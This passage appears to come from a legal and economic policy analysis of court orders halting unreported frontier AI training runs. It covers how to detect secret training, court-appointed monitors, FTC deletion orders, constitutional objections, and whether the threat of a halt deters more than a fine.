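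A secret continuation of pretraining would gain the developer little unless it was large. If the developer moved the run to 10,000 chips, a tenth of the original cluster, a 14-day pause would allow the equivalent of 1.4 days of training, less than 2 per cent of the run. Secret post-training is a more serious problem. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of better post-training was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining. At $2.50 per chip-hour, 10,000 chips would do $2 million of work in 80 hours.

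Internal use is harder still to detect. A few servers can run a finished model for a small team, and their electricity use would not stand out from the rest of the data centre's. A court enforcing a ban on internal use would have to rely mostly on records of who had accessed the weights and on employees willing to report a violation.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the readiness of methods that governments could use to halt dangerous AI work together. Many of these methods would also help a court supervise one company. They gave a high rating to periodic inspections, continuous monitoring of data centres, and data-centre-level controls, meaning that these methods face no technological hurdle. They gave a medium rating to placing auditors inside a company, and a low one to monitoring through special chip features or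 software, meaning that even working prototypes were lacking.

Barnett and colleagues call these ratings preliminary, but the ratings suggest that a court could check a pause today with inspectors, meters and logs, without waiting for new chips. The court would also have an easier task than the governments in most of their plans, because it would supervise one known company whose staff could be jailed for disobeying the order.

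A judge could appoint a monitor with technical training to do this work. The developer would worry about its secrets, and the FRONTIER Act's rules for annual auditors suggest a compromise. They give the auditor access to all the records, staff and systems needed for the audit, but let the developer require on-site review and restrict note-taking and copying.

The monitor could also record a cryptographic hash of the last checkpoint, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. When the pause ends, the monitor recalculates the hash to confirm that training is resuming from the same weights. A matching hash does not prove that the developer didn't train another copy during the pause, so the monitor still needs the job logs.

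If the developer refused to stop, the judge could appoint someone else to carry out the order, in addition to imposing fines. Rule 70 lets a court do this when a party fails to perform an act that its judgment requires, and the disobedient party bears the expense. An appointed engineer could then save the checkpoint and end the job. A preliminary injunction counts as a judgment under this rule, but a TRO normally does not.

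### What the FTC's deletion orders achieved

The FTC has several times required companies to delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the practice to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that misused Facebook data. The company had already collapsed, so the order had little effect on it.

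Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, was still in business when the FTC accused it of keeping photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. The settlement, the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, gave the company 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete every model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with users' facial and other biometric data. That wording is broader than the FRONTIER Act's "substantial part". The company had to confirm each deletion under oath but could keep material it needed as evidence. The FTC could demand records and interview staff.

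Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the deletion requirement an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest. He contrasted it with earlier settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion but both kept their algorithms.

Everalbum seems to have lost little from the FTC's order. In a 2022 compliance report, the company, by then renamed Paravision, told the FTC that it had shut the Ever app in September 2020, months before the order, and that it had not used Ever users' data in the face-recognition technology it was selling. It described that technology as among the highest ranked in the world. It also said it had confirmed the deletions on time, but did not mention any outside check.

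*Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) lists Kurbo and Rite Aid among the later cases. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo weight-loss app had collected from young children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete facial images and the algorithms built with them, after its security system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. It also accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, which probably mattered more than the deletion because Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020.

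Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all settled, so no judge decided whether the FTC could have forced them to delete their models. None of the three companies had to give up a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

The argument for deletion is that a company should not keep what it gained by breaking the law. *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) points out that deleting improperly obtained data after training leaves its influence spread throughout the weights, so the remedy has to reach the model. That argument is weaker for an unreported run. The data and chips may have been legal, and the developer could have trained the same model if it had filed a report. The public lost a chance to review the model in time. Holding the model back until the agency has reviewed it restores much of that chance, while deletion goes much further. Deletion makes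 more sense if the model is too dangerous to keep, but the agency would then need evidence of the danger in addition to the missing report.

### A narrow order for the 90-day run

Suppose the law bars training until the agency has had 10 days to review a complete report. The employee has brought both the chip records and the alarming virus test, and the judge grants a TRO on day 40. A narrow order could require the developer to:

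1. save a checkpoint by the end of the day, stop the named job, and not continue the run on any other computers;
2. stop using, modifying, copying or sharing the run's checkpoints, or training other models on their outputs, except to test their safety, secure them or preserve evidence;
3. keep all checkpoints, logs and messages about the run;
4. file the complete report within 48 hours, with a sworn statement of when training stopped and where every checkpoint is;
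5. give a court-appointed monitor access to job logs, cloud bills and electricity readings, but not permission to copy code or weights.

The order should say that the developer may use its chips for other lawful work, including serving customers. The agency would also serve the order on the cloud company that hosts the run.

The conditions for release matter as much as the prohibitions. The agency should have one day to name anything missing from the report. If it names nothing, the report should count as complete from the day the developer filed it. The pause would end automatically after the 10-day review unless the agency persuaded the judge that resuming would be dangerous. The restrictions on existing checkpoints could end then too, or when the developer had secured its servers, whichever came later. By comparison, section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give the secretary 14 days to answer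 a request to lift an emergency order. At $6 million a day, that wait could cost $84 million.

If the developer filed a complete report on day 42, the review would end on day 52, two days before the TRO expired. Training would resume on day 53 and finish on day 102. The 12 lost days would cost the developer about $72 million in idle chips, or less if it used the chips for other work. If the employee had brought only the chip records, the judge would probably order only the third and fourth items and let the training continue.

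## Free speech, jury trial and property objections

A developer facing a pause that could cost $72 million would also argue that the order, or the law behind it, is unconstitutional. Its most far-reaching argument is that the government cannot require the report, because if the reporting duty is invalid, a judge cannot enforce it. Its next best argument is that a ban on releasing a model censors speech. The right to a jury trial mainly limits fines. The weakest claims are that a pause in training restricts speech or takes property.

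### Whether the government can demand the report

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the three main standards courts use to review laws that force companies to disclose information.

| Standard | What it covers | What the government must show |
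|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | The law directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

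Laws rarely survive the first standard and usually survive the third, so the choice of standard often decides the case.

The first major test for AI is *X.AI v. Bonta*. A California law known as AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including the data's sources and whether any of it is under copyright. xAI partly complied, sued the state's attorney general, and on January 16, 2026 asked for a preliminary injunction against the law. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request on March 4.

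The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of Bernal's reasoning. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He applied *Central Hudson* instead of the more lenient *Zauderer*, which the Supreme Court has mostly used for misleading advertising. He did not believe that the summaries would be useless to every consumer. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win later, if evidence showed that the summaries were of little use or that the law required more than necessary.

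xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It presented its case to the Ninth Circuit on November 18. The court had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime.

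California's defence of AB 2013 would only partly apply to a law about training runs. A notice sent to an agency before training begins does not help anyone choose a product, so a court might not treat it as commercial speech and might apply strict scrutiny. The government would then have to rely on public safety, which is a stronger interest than consumer information, and show that it asked for no more information than it needed.

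The Ninth Circuit has been much more willing to let states compel companies to disclose facts than opinions. In 2024 it blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation, though it suggested that a state could require them to disclose their existing policies. It also blocked a law that made online services assess the risks their products posed to children. Those assessments went to the attorney general, not the public, so keeping a report confidential does not by itself overcome the free speech objection. In November 2026 the court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure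 Requirements*.

A run's location, start date, number of chips and planned operations are facts, as are the results of tests the developer has already carried out. A developer's estimate of the chance that its model will cause a catastrophe looks more like the child-safety assessments. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, and this advice matters even more if a court can halt training over a missing item. A careful drafter would tie the halt only to the factual items and state that those items remain binding if a court strikes down the rest. The agency could then still stop a run if the developer had hidden the run's size and location.

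The timing of this objection also matters. A developer that refuses to report and is sued for a fine can argue in its defence that the law is invalid. A developer that ignores an injunction may be punished even if the law is later found invalid. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the punishment of civil rights marchers, including Martin Luther King Jr., for disobeying an injunction without first asking a court to lift it. Two years later, the Court found that the city had applied the parade ordinance behind that injunction unconstitutionally. A developer under a halt order would likewise have to stop training before contesting the order, which gives it a strong reason to challenge the reporting law early, as xAI did.

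### Whether a halt on training restricts speech

A prior restraint is an order that stops someone from speaking or publishing, rather than punishing them afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. A halt on training can be a prior restraint only if training counts as expression, and the closest precedents concern computer code.

In the 1990s, federal export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint. It reasoned that cryptographers used source code, the human-readable form of a program, to explain their ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so it is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit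 protected source code more broadly. But because code also makes computers do things, the court applied an intermediate standard that lets the government regulate code for good reasons unrelated to its message.

The newest appeals court ruling, on a New Jersey ban on giving unlicensed residents computer files for 3D-printing guns, is less favourable to developers. Judge Cheryl Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) holds that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code expresses something. Krause observed that robbing a bank can teach others how to do it, but nobody has a right to rob one. Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to decide when code is protected, and the Court ordered New Jersey to respond by October 26, according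 to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026).

Under Krause's test, most of a training run looks functional, because chips adjust billions of numbers that no person will read. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write but not the resulting weights. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program. Krause points out that the *Bernstein* panel expressed no opinion on object code, so the case supports this comparison less than Mark and Scher suggest when they say the court refused to protect object code. Their distinction is still useful, because a halt order stops engineers from running their training code but leaves them free to publish and discuss it.

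Developers have a better argument about the choices that shape a model. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that choosing training data, alignment objectives and guardrails is a form of editorial control. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Özden (2026) argues similarly from *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), which treated custom wedding websites as their designer's speech. Anthropic writes a constitution setting out the values it wants Claude to have and trains the model on it, which arguably also expresses those values.

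That argument fits some post-training quite well, but it would not necessarily defeat a halt. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials wanted to close a bookstore for a year because customers used it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar the closure, since it had nothing to do with the books and the owners could sell them elsewhere. A halt over a missing report likewise has nothing to do with the content of the model's outputs.

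The developer could answer that the law in *Arcara* applied to any building, whereas a frontier reporting law singles out companies whose products generate speech. It could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. But a threshold of 10^26 operations selects models by their likely power, not by their message. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court assumed that forcing a sale of TikTok burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern was Chinese access to data, and upheld a law that named the company. A temporary pause that the developer can end by filing a report should be easier to defend than that law.

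New York's constitution is stricter. When *Arcara* returned to the state's highest court, the judges refused to allow the closure unless officials showed that no milder measure would stop the prostitution. A developer halted under New York law could cite that ruling to argue that the attorney general must first try a compliance injunction.

### Why release is different

A ban on release affects what the public can read. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway rejected Character Technologies' free-speech argument for dismissing claims over a teenager's death, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports. She was "not prepared" to call a chatbot's output speech at that stage, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output. A developer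 barred from releasing a model could also assert its users' right to receive the model's output, without having to prove that the model or its training was speech.

The strength of the objection depends on why the government wants the ban. If the only reason is a missing report, the ban resembles a permit rule. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court let Chicago require permits for large gatherings in its parks, whatever their subject, because the rules gave officials clear standards and applicants could go to court. Mark and Scher think courts would probably uphold even a system requiring government approval before release if its procedures were good enough. If officials judged the content of a model's answers, those procedures would need to resemble the ones the Court required for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965): a short delay, a prompt decision by a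 judge, and a burden on the government to justify the ban.

The virus test changes this analysis in the example of the 90-day run. If an agency opposes release because the model explains how to make a virus more contagious, it is objecting to information. Evidence of danger makes irreparable harm easier to prove, but it also makes the order look more like censorship.

The government has won such a case once. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, based on public sources and interviews, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly allows injunctions. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary restraining order on March 9 and a preliminary injunction on March 26. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might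 help a medium-sized country build the bomb sooner and that wrongly ruling for the magazine could end in nuclear war.

The injunction lasted about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter from another writer containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled. The magazine printed the article that November.

*Progressive* shows that a judge may accept a fairly uncertain chain of events if the possible harm is large enough, but it is a weak precedent because no higher court reviewed it. The practical problem may also be smaller with AI, because a rival needs enormous computing power to reproduce a frontier model, whereas someone who knows the main idea behind a hydrogen bomb can write it in a letter. A judge could also allow release with a filter that blocks answers about viruses, rather than ban the whole model.

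Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI could test these arguments because it seeks to change how ChatGPT responds. That is much closer to regulating speech than stopping a training run over an unfiled form would be.

A halt that would otherwise be lawful is unconstitutional if officials seek it to punish a company for its opinions. Reason's *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (2026) reports that when Judge Lin first ruled on the government's blacklisting of Anthropic in March 2026, she wrote that it "appears to be classic First Amendment retaliation". An agency that went to court only against its critics would invite the same claim, even if each of them had failed to file a required report. Records showing that it treated other late filers the same way would be its best defence.

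### Jury trial

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in federal cases of the kind that English courts of law once heard. Those courts mostly awarded money, while separate courts of equity, which sat without juries, issued injunctions. This division now makes it harder for federal agencies to impose fines themselves but has little effect on injunctions.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court overturned a $300,000 penalty that the SEC had imposed for securities fraud in its own proceedings. The Court held that a penalty meant to punish is a legal remedy, so the defendant was entitled to a jury. An exception for "public rights" allowed the Labor Department in *Atlas Roofing* (1977) to fine employers, without a jury, for breaking workplace safety rules. Failing to report a training run resembles those violations more than fraud, which common-law courts have tried for centuries. But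 the majority in *Jarkesy* warned against stretching the exception, so Congress could not safely depend on it.

A later decision gives agencies a way to keep issuing fines. The Federal Communications Commission had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million for mishandling customers' location data. On June 4, 2026, the Court upheld the commission's procedure for issuing such fines 8–1, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove its case to a jury from the beginning. Until the government wins, no interest accrues and the commission cannot hold the unpaid fine against the company.

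An AI agency could use the same procedure for missing reports, but a developer in the middle of a 90-day run could ignore the fine, finish training and wait for a lawsuit. A judge can grant a TRO or preliminary injunction during the run, without a jury. *Jarkesy* is therefore a reason to give the government an injunction power even if the law also contains large fines. *Jarkesy* does not affect New York's $1,000 daily fine, because the Seventh Amendment does not apply to the states. State constitutions, however, have their own jury rules.

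In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a defendant facing civil penalties in court has a right to have a jury decide whether it broke the law. If the government seeks both fines and a permanent injunction, the jury must therefore decide any facts the two claims share, such as whether the training run passed 10^26 operations. The court can issue a preliminary injunction before the jury reaches a verdict.

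Large contempt fines can also require a jury. In *International Union, United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge had set a schedule of fines for violating an injunction during a coal strike, then fined the union more than $64 million. The Supreme Court held that $52 million of this, payable to the state and two counties, was criminal punishment and required a jury trial. The Court said no jury is needed for daily fines that stop once someone performs a required act. A judge could therefore fine a developer every day until it filed its report, but might need a jury to impose a huge fine for secretly training during a pause. This makes the compliance injunction slightly easier to enforce than the halt order.

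### Whether a pause takes property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A developer could argue that idling $6 million worth of computing a day takes the use of its chips, or of its rental contract for them.

A developer's claim for compensation over a paused training run would probably fail, as two cases about wartime mines show. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government had to compensate the owner of a coal mine that it had seized and run to prevent a strike. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the government had ordered gold mines to close to free their workers and equipment for more urgent production. Most of the mines stayed shut for more than two years, but the Supreme Court awarded nothing because the government had never taken possession of them. Pausing a run resembles closing the gold mines,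 unless officials also take over the cluster to train a model of their own, which would resemble seizing the coal mine.

Outside wartime, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), weighing a rule's economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action. In *Tahoe-Sierra v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A 14-day pause is far shorter, and the developer can use its chips for other work. A company that starts a run without filing a report it knows the law requires also cannot reasonably expect to finish without interruption.

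A developer might have a better claim if the halt lasted for many months after it filed, or if a court ordered it to delete the weights. Even then, the court would normally award money rather than restore the run. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that courts generally need not block a taking as long as the owner can sue for compensation. The property objection could therefore make a halt more expensive for the government, but would rarely prevent one.

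The duty to report raises a more serious property question than the pause does. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports that xAI, in its case against AB 2013, argued that the law would "eviscerate" the protection of its trade secrets without compensation. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that Bernal found this claim too abstract, but a developer with a specific secret might have a stronger claim. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette companies' secret ingredient lists.

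Confidential filing mostly resolves the property objection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's disclosure of a company's pesticide data could amount to a taking of property if the agency had promised to keep the data secret, but not if the law openly allowed disclosure when the company submitted it. An AI reporting law could require a developer to give regulators a training run's location and technical details, and make public only the fact that the developer had filed.

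## Whether the threat of a halt deters more than a fine

Confidential filing removes one reason to hide a training run, but a developer may still want to avoid questions about its safety plans or to start before a waiting period ends. Whether it reports anyway depends partly on what it expects to lose if it doesn't. The idle chips and delayed sales from a three-week halt could cost a leading developer hundreds of times as much as New York's maximum fine for a first violation. But a halt is much less likely than a fine, because a court has to act during the run to halt it, whereas the government can seek a fine long afterwards.

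### The expected cost of each penalty

If q is the chance that the developer has to pay a fine and F is the size of the fine, the expected cost of the fine is

q × F

The expected cost of a halt is

h × (c × D + L)

where h is the chance that a court halts the run before it ends, c is the daily cost of the pause, D is its length in days, and L is what the developer loses by falling behind its competitors.

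In the example of the 90-day run, idle chips cost about $6 million a day, so a 21-day halt would waste $126 million of computing. If the finished model would have earned an extra $20 million a day, the delay would cost another $420 million, for a total of $546 million. A developer well behind its competitors might lose only the $126 million.

The chance of a fine can be fairly high. The government usually has years to sue, and the developer gives itself away when it releases the model. Suppose q is 80 per cent. The two threats then deter equally when

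h = q × F / (c × D + L)

The table gives this break-even value for three fines.

| Fine | Total for the run | Expected cost | Break-even h, idle chips only | Break-even h, with lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One penalty of $1 million | $1 million | $0.8 million | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| $10,000 a day | $0.9 million | $0.72 million | 0.6% | 0.13% |
| $1 million a day | $90 million | $72 million | 57% | 13% |

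The threat of a halt easily deters more than the two small fines. For a leading developer, a 1 in 500 chance of a three-week halt has a higher expected cost than a certain fine of $1 million. It is much harder for a halt to deter more than the largest fine. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of $1 million a day for breaking its general reporting duties, though not for a missing registration. A 2025 bill would make $1 million a day the minimum fine for deploying a covered model without complying with a federal evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

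For a court to halt a run, the agency must discover it before it ends, a judge must be willing to stop it, and the order must arrive in time. The probability of a halt, h, is the product of these three chances. Suppose they are 40, 10 and 50 per cent for a run that shows no sign of danger, under a law that leaves the usual four-part test in place. Then h is 2 per cent, and the threat of a halt has an expected cost of about $11 million even for a leading developer, which would lose $546 million if halted. A certain fine of $15 million would deter more.

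A law could ban training without a report and spare the agency from proving irreparable harm. If the chance that the judge is willing to order a halt then rises to 90 per cent, and the chance of an order in time to 80 per cent, h is 29 per cent. The expected cost of the halt is then $157 million for the leading developer, about twice the expected cost of the $1 million daily fine. For the developer with no lead to lose, it is $36 million, about half the expected cost of the fine. Doubling the chance of discovery to 80 per cent would double both halt figures and make the halt roughly equal to the fine for the second developer.

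These percentages are guesses, but the calculation shows why a halt deters some companies more than others. It also shows that a large enough fine can deter more than a halt. The EU's AI Act sets a maximum fine for general-purpose models of 3 per cent of revenue, which would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. At the same 80 per cent chance, the expected cost would be $480 million. An American court might well reduce a fine that large if the offence were only a failure to file a form.

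A court order can deter even if it comes late in a training run. A three-week halt on day 85 of a 90-day run interrupts only the last five days of training, but it delays the finished model by three weeks.

The developer may face both penalties, so it compares their total with what it gains by staying silent. If the law requires only a registration form, skipping it saves little, and a small fine should persuade any developer without another motive for secrecy to file. A waiting period gives developers a much stronger reason not to file. A developer whose chips are ready on the day it should have filed could save 30 days worth $26 million each, or $780 million, by ignoring a 30-day wait. The $1 million daily fine and the stronger halt threat have a combined expected cost of only $229 million. If the chance of being halted is 29 per cent, the developer would have to expect a halt to last about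 104 days for the risk to cancel out a 30-day head start.

### Certainty, prices and permission

The economic theory behind this comparison comes largely from Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*, reprinted in a later collection (Becker 1974). Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. If the chance of punishment doubles and the punishment halves, the expected penalty stays the same, so someone indifferent to risk will behave as before. Someone who dislikes risk fears a severe but unlikely penalty more, while someone who likes risk responds more to the likelihood of getting caught.

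A company with several successful products may respond to a possible loss of $546 million much as the formula predicts. A start-up that has borrowed heavily for a single run could go bankrupt if the run finished three weeks late, so it would fear a halt more than the formula predicts. A founder who is already risking the company to win a race might fear a halt less.

Becker also pointed out that a fine costs society almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it, because the money goes to someone else, whereas nobody receives what a prisoner loses. A halt resembles imprisonment in this respect, since nobody receives the computing that the idle chips would have done. If a fine and a halt would deter a developer equally, the fine therefore costs society less, unless the public needs the run itself to stop.

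Very high punishments can also make judges or juries unwilling to convict, as he noted, and a small extension of the model shows how this could weaken a halt. Suppose a judge's willingness to grant one falls steadily from 90 per cent for a very short pause to zero for a pause of 60 days:

chance of approval = 0.9 × (1 − D/60)

Multiplying this by D gives the expected length of the pause, before allowing for discovery and speed. The expected pause is 12.3 days if the agency asks for 21 days, 13.5 if it asks for 30, and 7.5 if it asks for 50. Beyond the halfway point of 30 days, asking for a longer halt shortens the expected pause and so weakens the threat.

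Research on ordinary crime supports the emphasis on likelihood. Durlauf and Nagin's review found that the certainty of punishment strongly deters crime, but found little evidence that more severe punishment adds much. Most of that research concerns people deciding whether to steal or assault someone. A company whose lawyers and finance staff estimate the penalty may give its size more weight than a burglar does.

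Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, distinguished a price, which someone pays to do a permitted thing, from a sanction, which someone suffers for doing a forbidden thing. A tax on each tonne of pollution rises gradually with the pollution, whereas the penalty for speeding jumps once a driver passes the speed limit. Cooter argued that officials should use prices if they can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is best, and sanctions if they know what conduct they want but can't easily measure the harm. Living Economics, an educational website, adds that setting the right rule may matter more than the size of the penalty, since most people obey a reasonable rule with a reasonable sanction.

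A duty to report fits the description of a sanction, because a legislature knows that it wants every developer to file but can hardly calculate how much a missed review harms the public. Yet a fine of $10,000 a day is less than 0.2 per cent of the daily cost of the chips, so a developer could treat it as a minor price for secrecy. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a similar effect at day-care centres in Haifa that introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents came late after the fine began, seemingly because paying made lateness acceptable, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped it.

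An order forbidding the run would be harder to treat as a price than a fine would. Cooter argues in *Expressive Law and Economics* that people can also adopt a legal rule as a moral commitment, so that they feel bad about breaking it. Engineers who would not care about an overdue form might refuse to work on a run that the law forbids. Their refusal could matter a good deal, because a frontier run needs many skilled people who can easily find other jobs.

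Lawyers discuss much the same choice in terms set by *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972). Under a property rule, nobody may take what someone else owns without the owner's consent, and a court can issue an injunction to prevent it. Under a liability rule, a person may take it and pay an amount set by a court or official. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains that this lets someone who values a right more than its holder does obtain it without negotiating first.

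If the public has a right to know about frontier runs, a $900,000 fine lets a rich developer buy its way out of that right for less than the cost of four hours of chip time. An injunction removes that option. Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a post on a law and economics blog, gives the usual rule of thumb that injunctions suit cases where value is hard to set in advance and bargaining is easy. The value of reviewing a training run is hard to set, and the developer doesn't need to bargain if filing the report ends the halt, though it would if the agency could demand more than the report.

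### Evidence from mines and workplaces

Nobody has tested whether the threat of a halt deters AI developers more than the threat of a fine. Mining offers the most useful comparison, because mine inspectors can order closures as well as issue citations that lead to fines.

*Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977), a study of the 1969 federal coal mine safety law, found that inspectors reduced deaths and injuries, while fines had a negligible effect. The inspectors' power to close part of a mine may explain some of the difference, but inspectors also found hazards that managers had missed and visited often enough that operators could expect them to notice violations.

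Larger fines seem to have done more. In 2006 Congress created a category of "flagrant" violations, with penalties of up to $220,000 each. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) followed coal mines before and after they were cited for one and found that injuries fell by 20 per cent and miners' productivity by 6 per cent. The lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. Inspectors issue these citations when something has gone badly wrong, so some of the mines might have improved anyway. A $220,000 fine is also large for a small mine, but it would pay for less than an hour of the computing in the 90-day run.

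Some mine operators didn't pay their fines. NPR (2015) found that mines with overdue penalties had an injury rate 50 per cent higher than mines that paid. This does not prove that unpaid fines caused the injuries, because careless operators may neglect both fines and safety. NPR also reviewed almost three dozen court cases over unpaid penalties, which took months or sometimes years and rarely produced payment. It would be easier to collect from a large AI company, but the company could still gain by paying late. If money earns 10 per cent a year, a $90 million fine paid three years late costs about $68 million in today's terms.

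The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines, issued over $1 billion in penalties from 2000 to 2017 but did not evaluate whether they deterred unsafe operations, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Did Not Evaluate Whether Civil Monetary Penalties Effectively Deterred Unsafe Mine* (2019).

The evidence for inspections is better. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 California workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs. In testimony to a House committee, Levine (2012) said that the inspections did not discernibly harm the firms'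 sales, credit ratings or ability to stay in business.

Because the state picked the workplaces randomly, the inspections probably caused the improvement. But each visit combined advice, attention from managers and sometimes a penalty, so the study cannot show whether halts deter more than fines. It suggests that a government can change firms' behaviour without imposing ruinous costs, though frontier developers are far richer than most of these employers and do not get such visits.

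### Automatic fines in Gujarat

Two experiments with factories in Gujarat, India, bear more directly on the problem of missing information. In the first, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants. Compliance rose only slightly. They attributed this to poor targeting, because the extra visits were random and found few of the worst polluters. The regulator could close plants, but it usually reserved large sanctions for severe offences, so a plant with an ordinary violation had little to fear from an inspection.

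*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports the second experiment, which covered 318 large coal-burning plants around the city of Surat, most of them textile factories. The regulator required every plant to install devices that continuously measured its soot and dust emissions. It then randomly assigned 162 plants to a market in which they had to hold a permit for each kilogram they emitted, and left the other 156 under the old rules.

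Each plant in the market paid a deposit, usually 200,000 rupees. If a plant held too few permits at the end of a four-to-six-week period, the regulator deducted a fine from the deposit, and the plant had to top it up. The fine was twice the highest permit price for each kilogram the plant was short. The regulator fined a couple of plants after the first period, which showed the others that it meant to enforce the rules. Plants in the market held enough permits 99 per cent of the time, whereas compliance with the old standards had been 66 per cent. Their emissions were 20 to 30 per cent lower than those of the other plants.

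Fines were only part of the reason for this result. Trading also made compliance cheaper, and the market measured total emissions instead of the concentration of pollution during a visit. Still, the experiment shows that fairly modest penalties can work well when firms expect to pay them.

An earlier trial found that the monitoring devices had no effect by themselves, and under the old rules officials could use the readings to plan visits but not to impose penalties. These details apply more directly to a reporting law, because an agency that learned of a training run from electricity data or chip orders could have the same problem if a court would not accept that evidence.

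The other detail is that the market's rules filled gaps in a plant's readings with assumed emissions, which were set higher the more data the plant left out. Plants that failed to report therefore had to buy more permits, and Greenstone and colleagues found that plants in the market reported more of their data than plants outside it. An AI law could similarly presume that an undisclosed run on a large cluster had passed 10^26 operations unless the developer produced records showing otherwise.

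Congress could also copy the deposit by requiring a developer to lodge $100 million before its first frontier run and deducting $1 million for each day that a run went unreported. This would make a fine much more certain. The developer might object that an automatic deduction denied it a jury trial, so the law would probably have to let it demand one before the government kept the money. A deposit also wouldn't affect a company that never lodged one.

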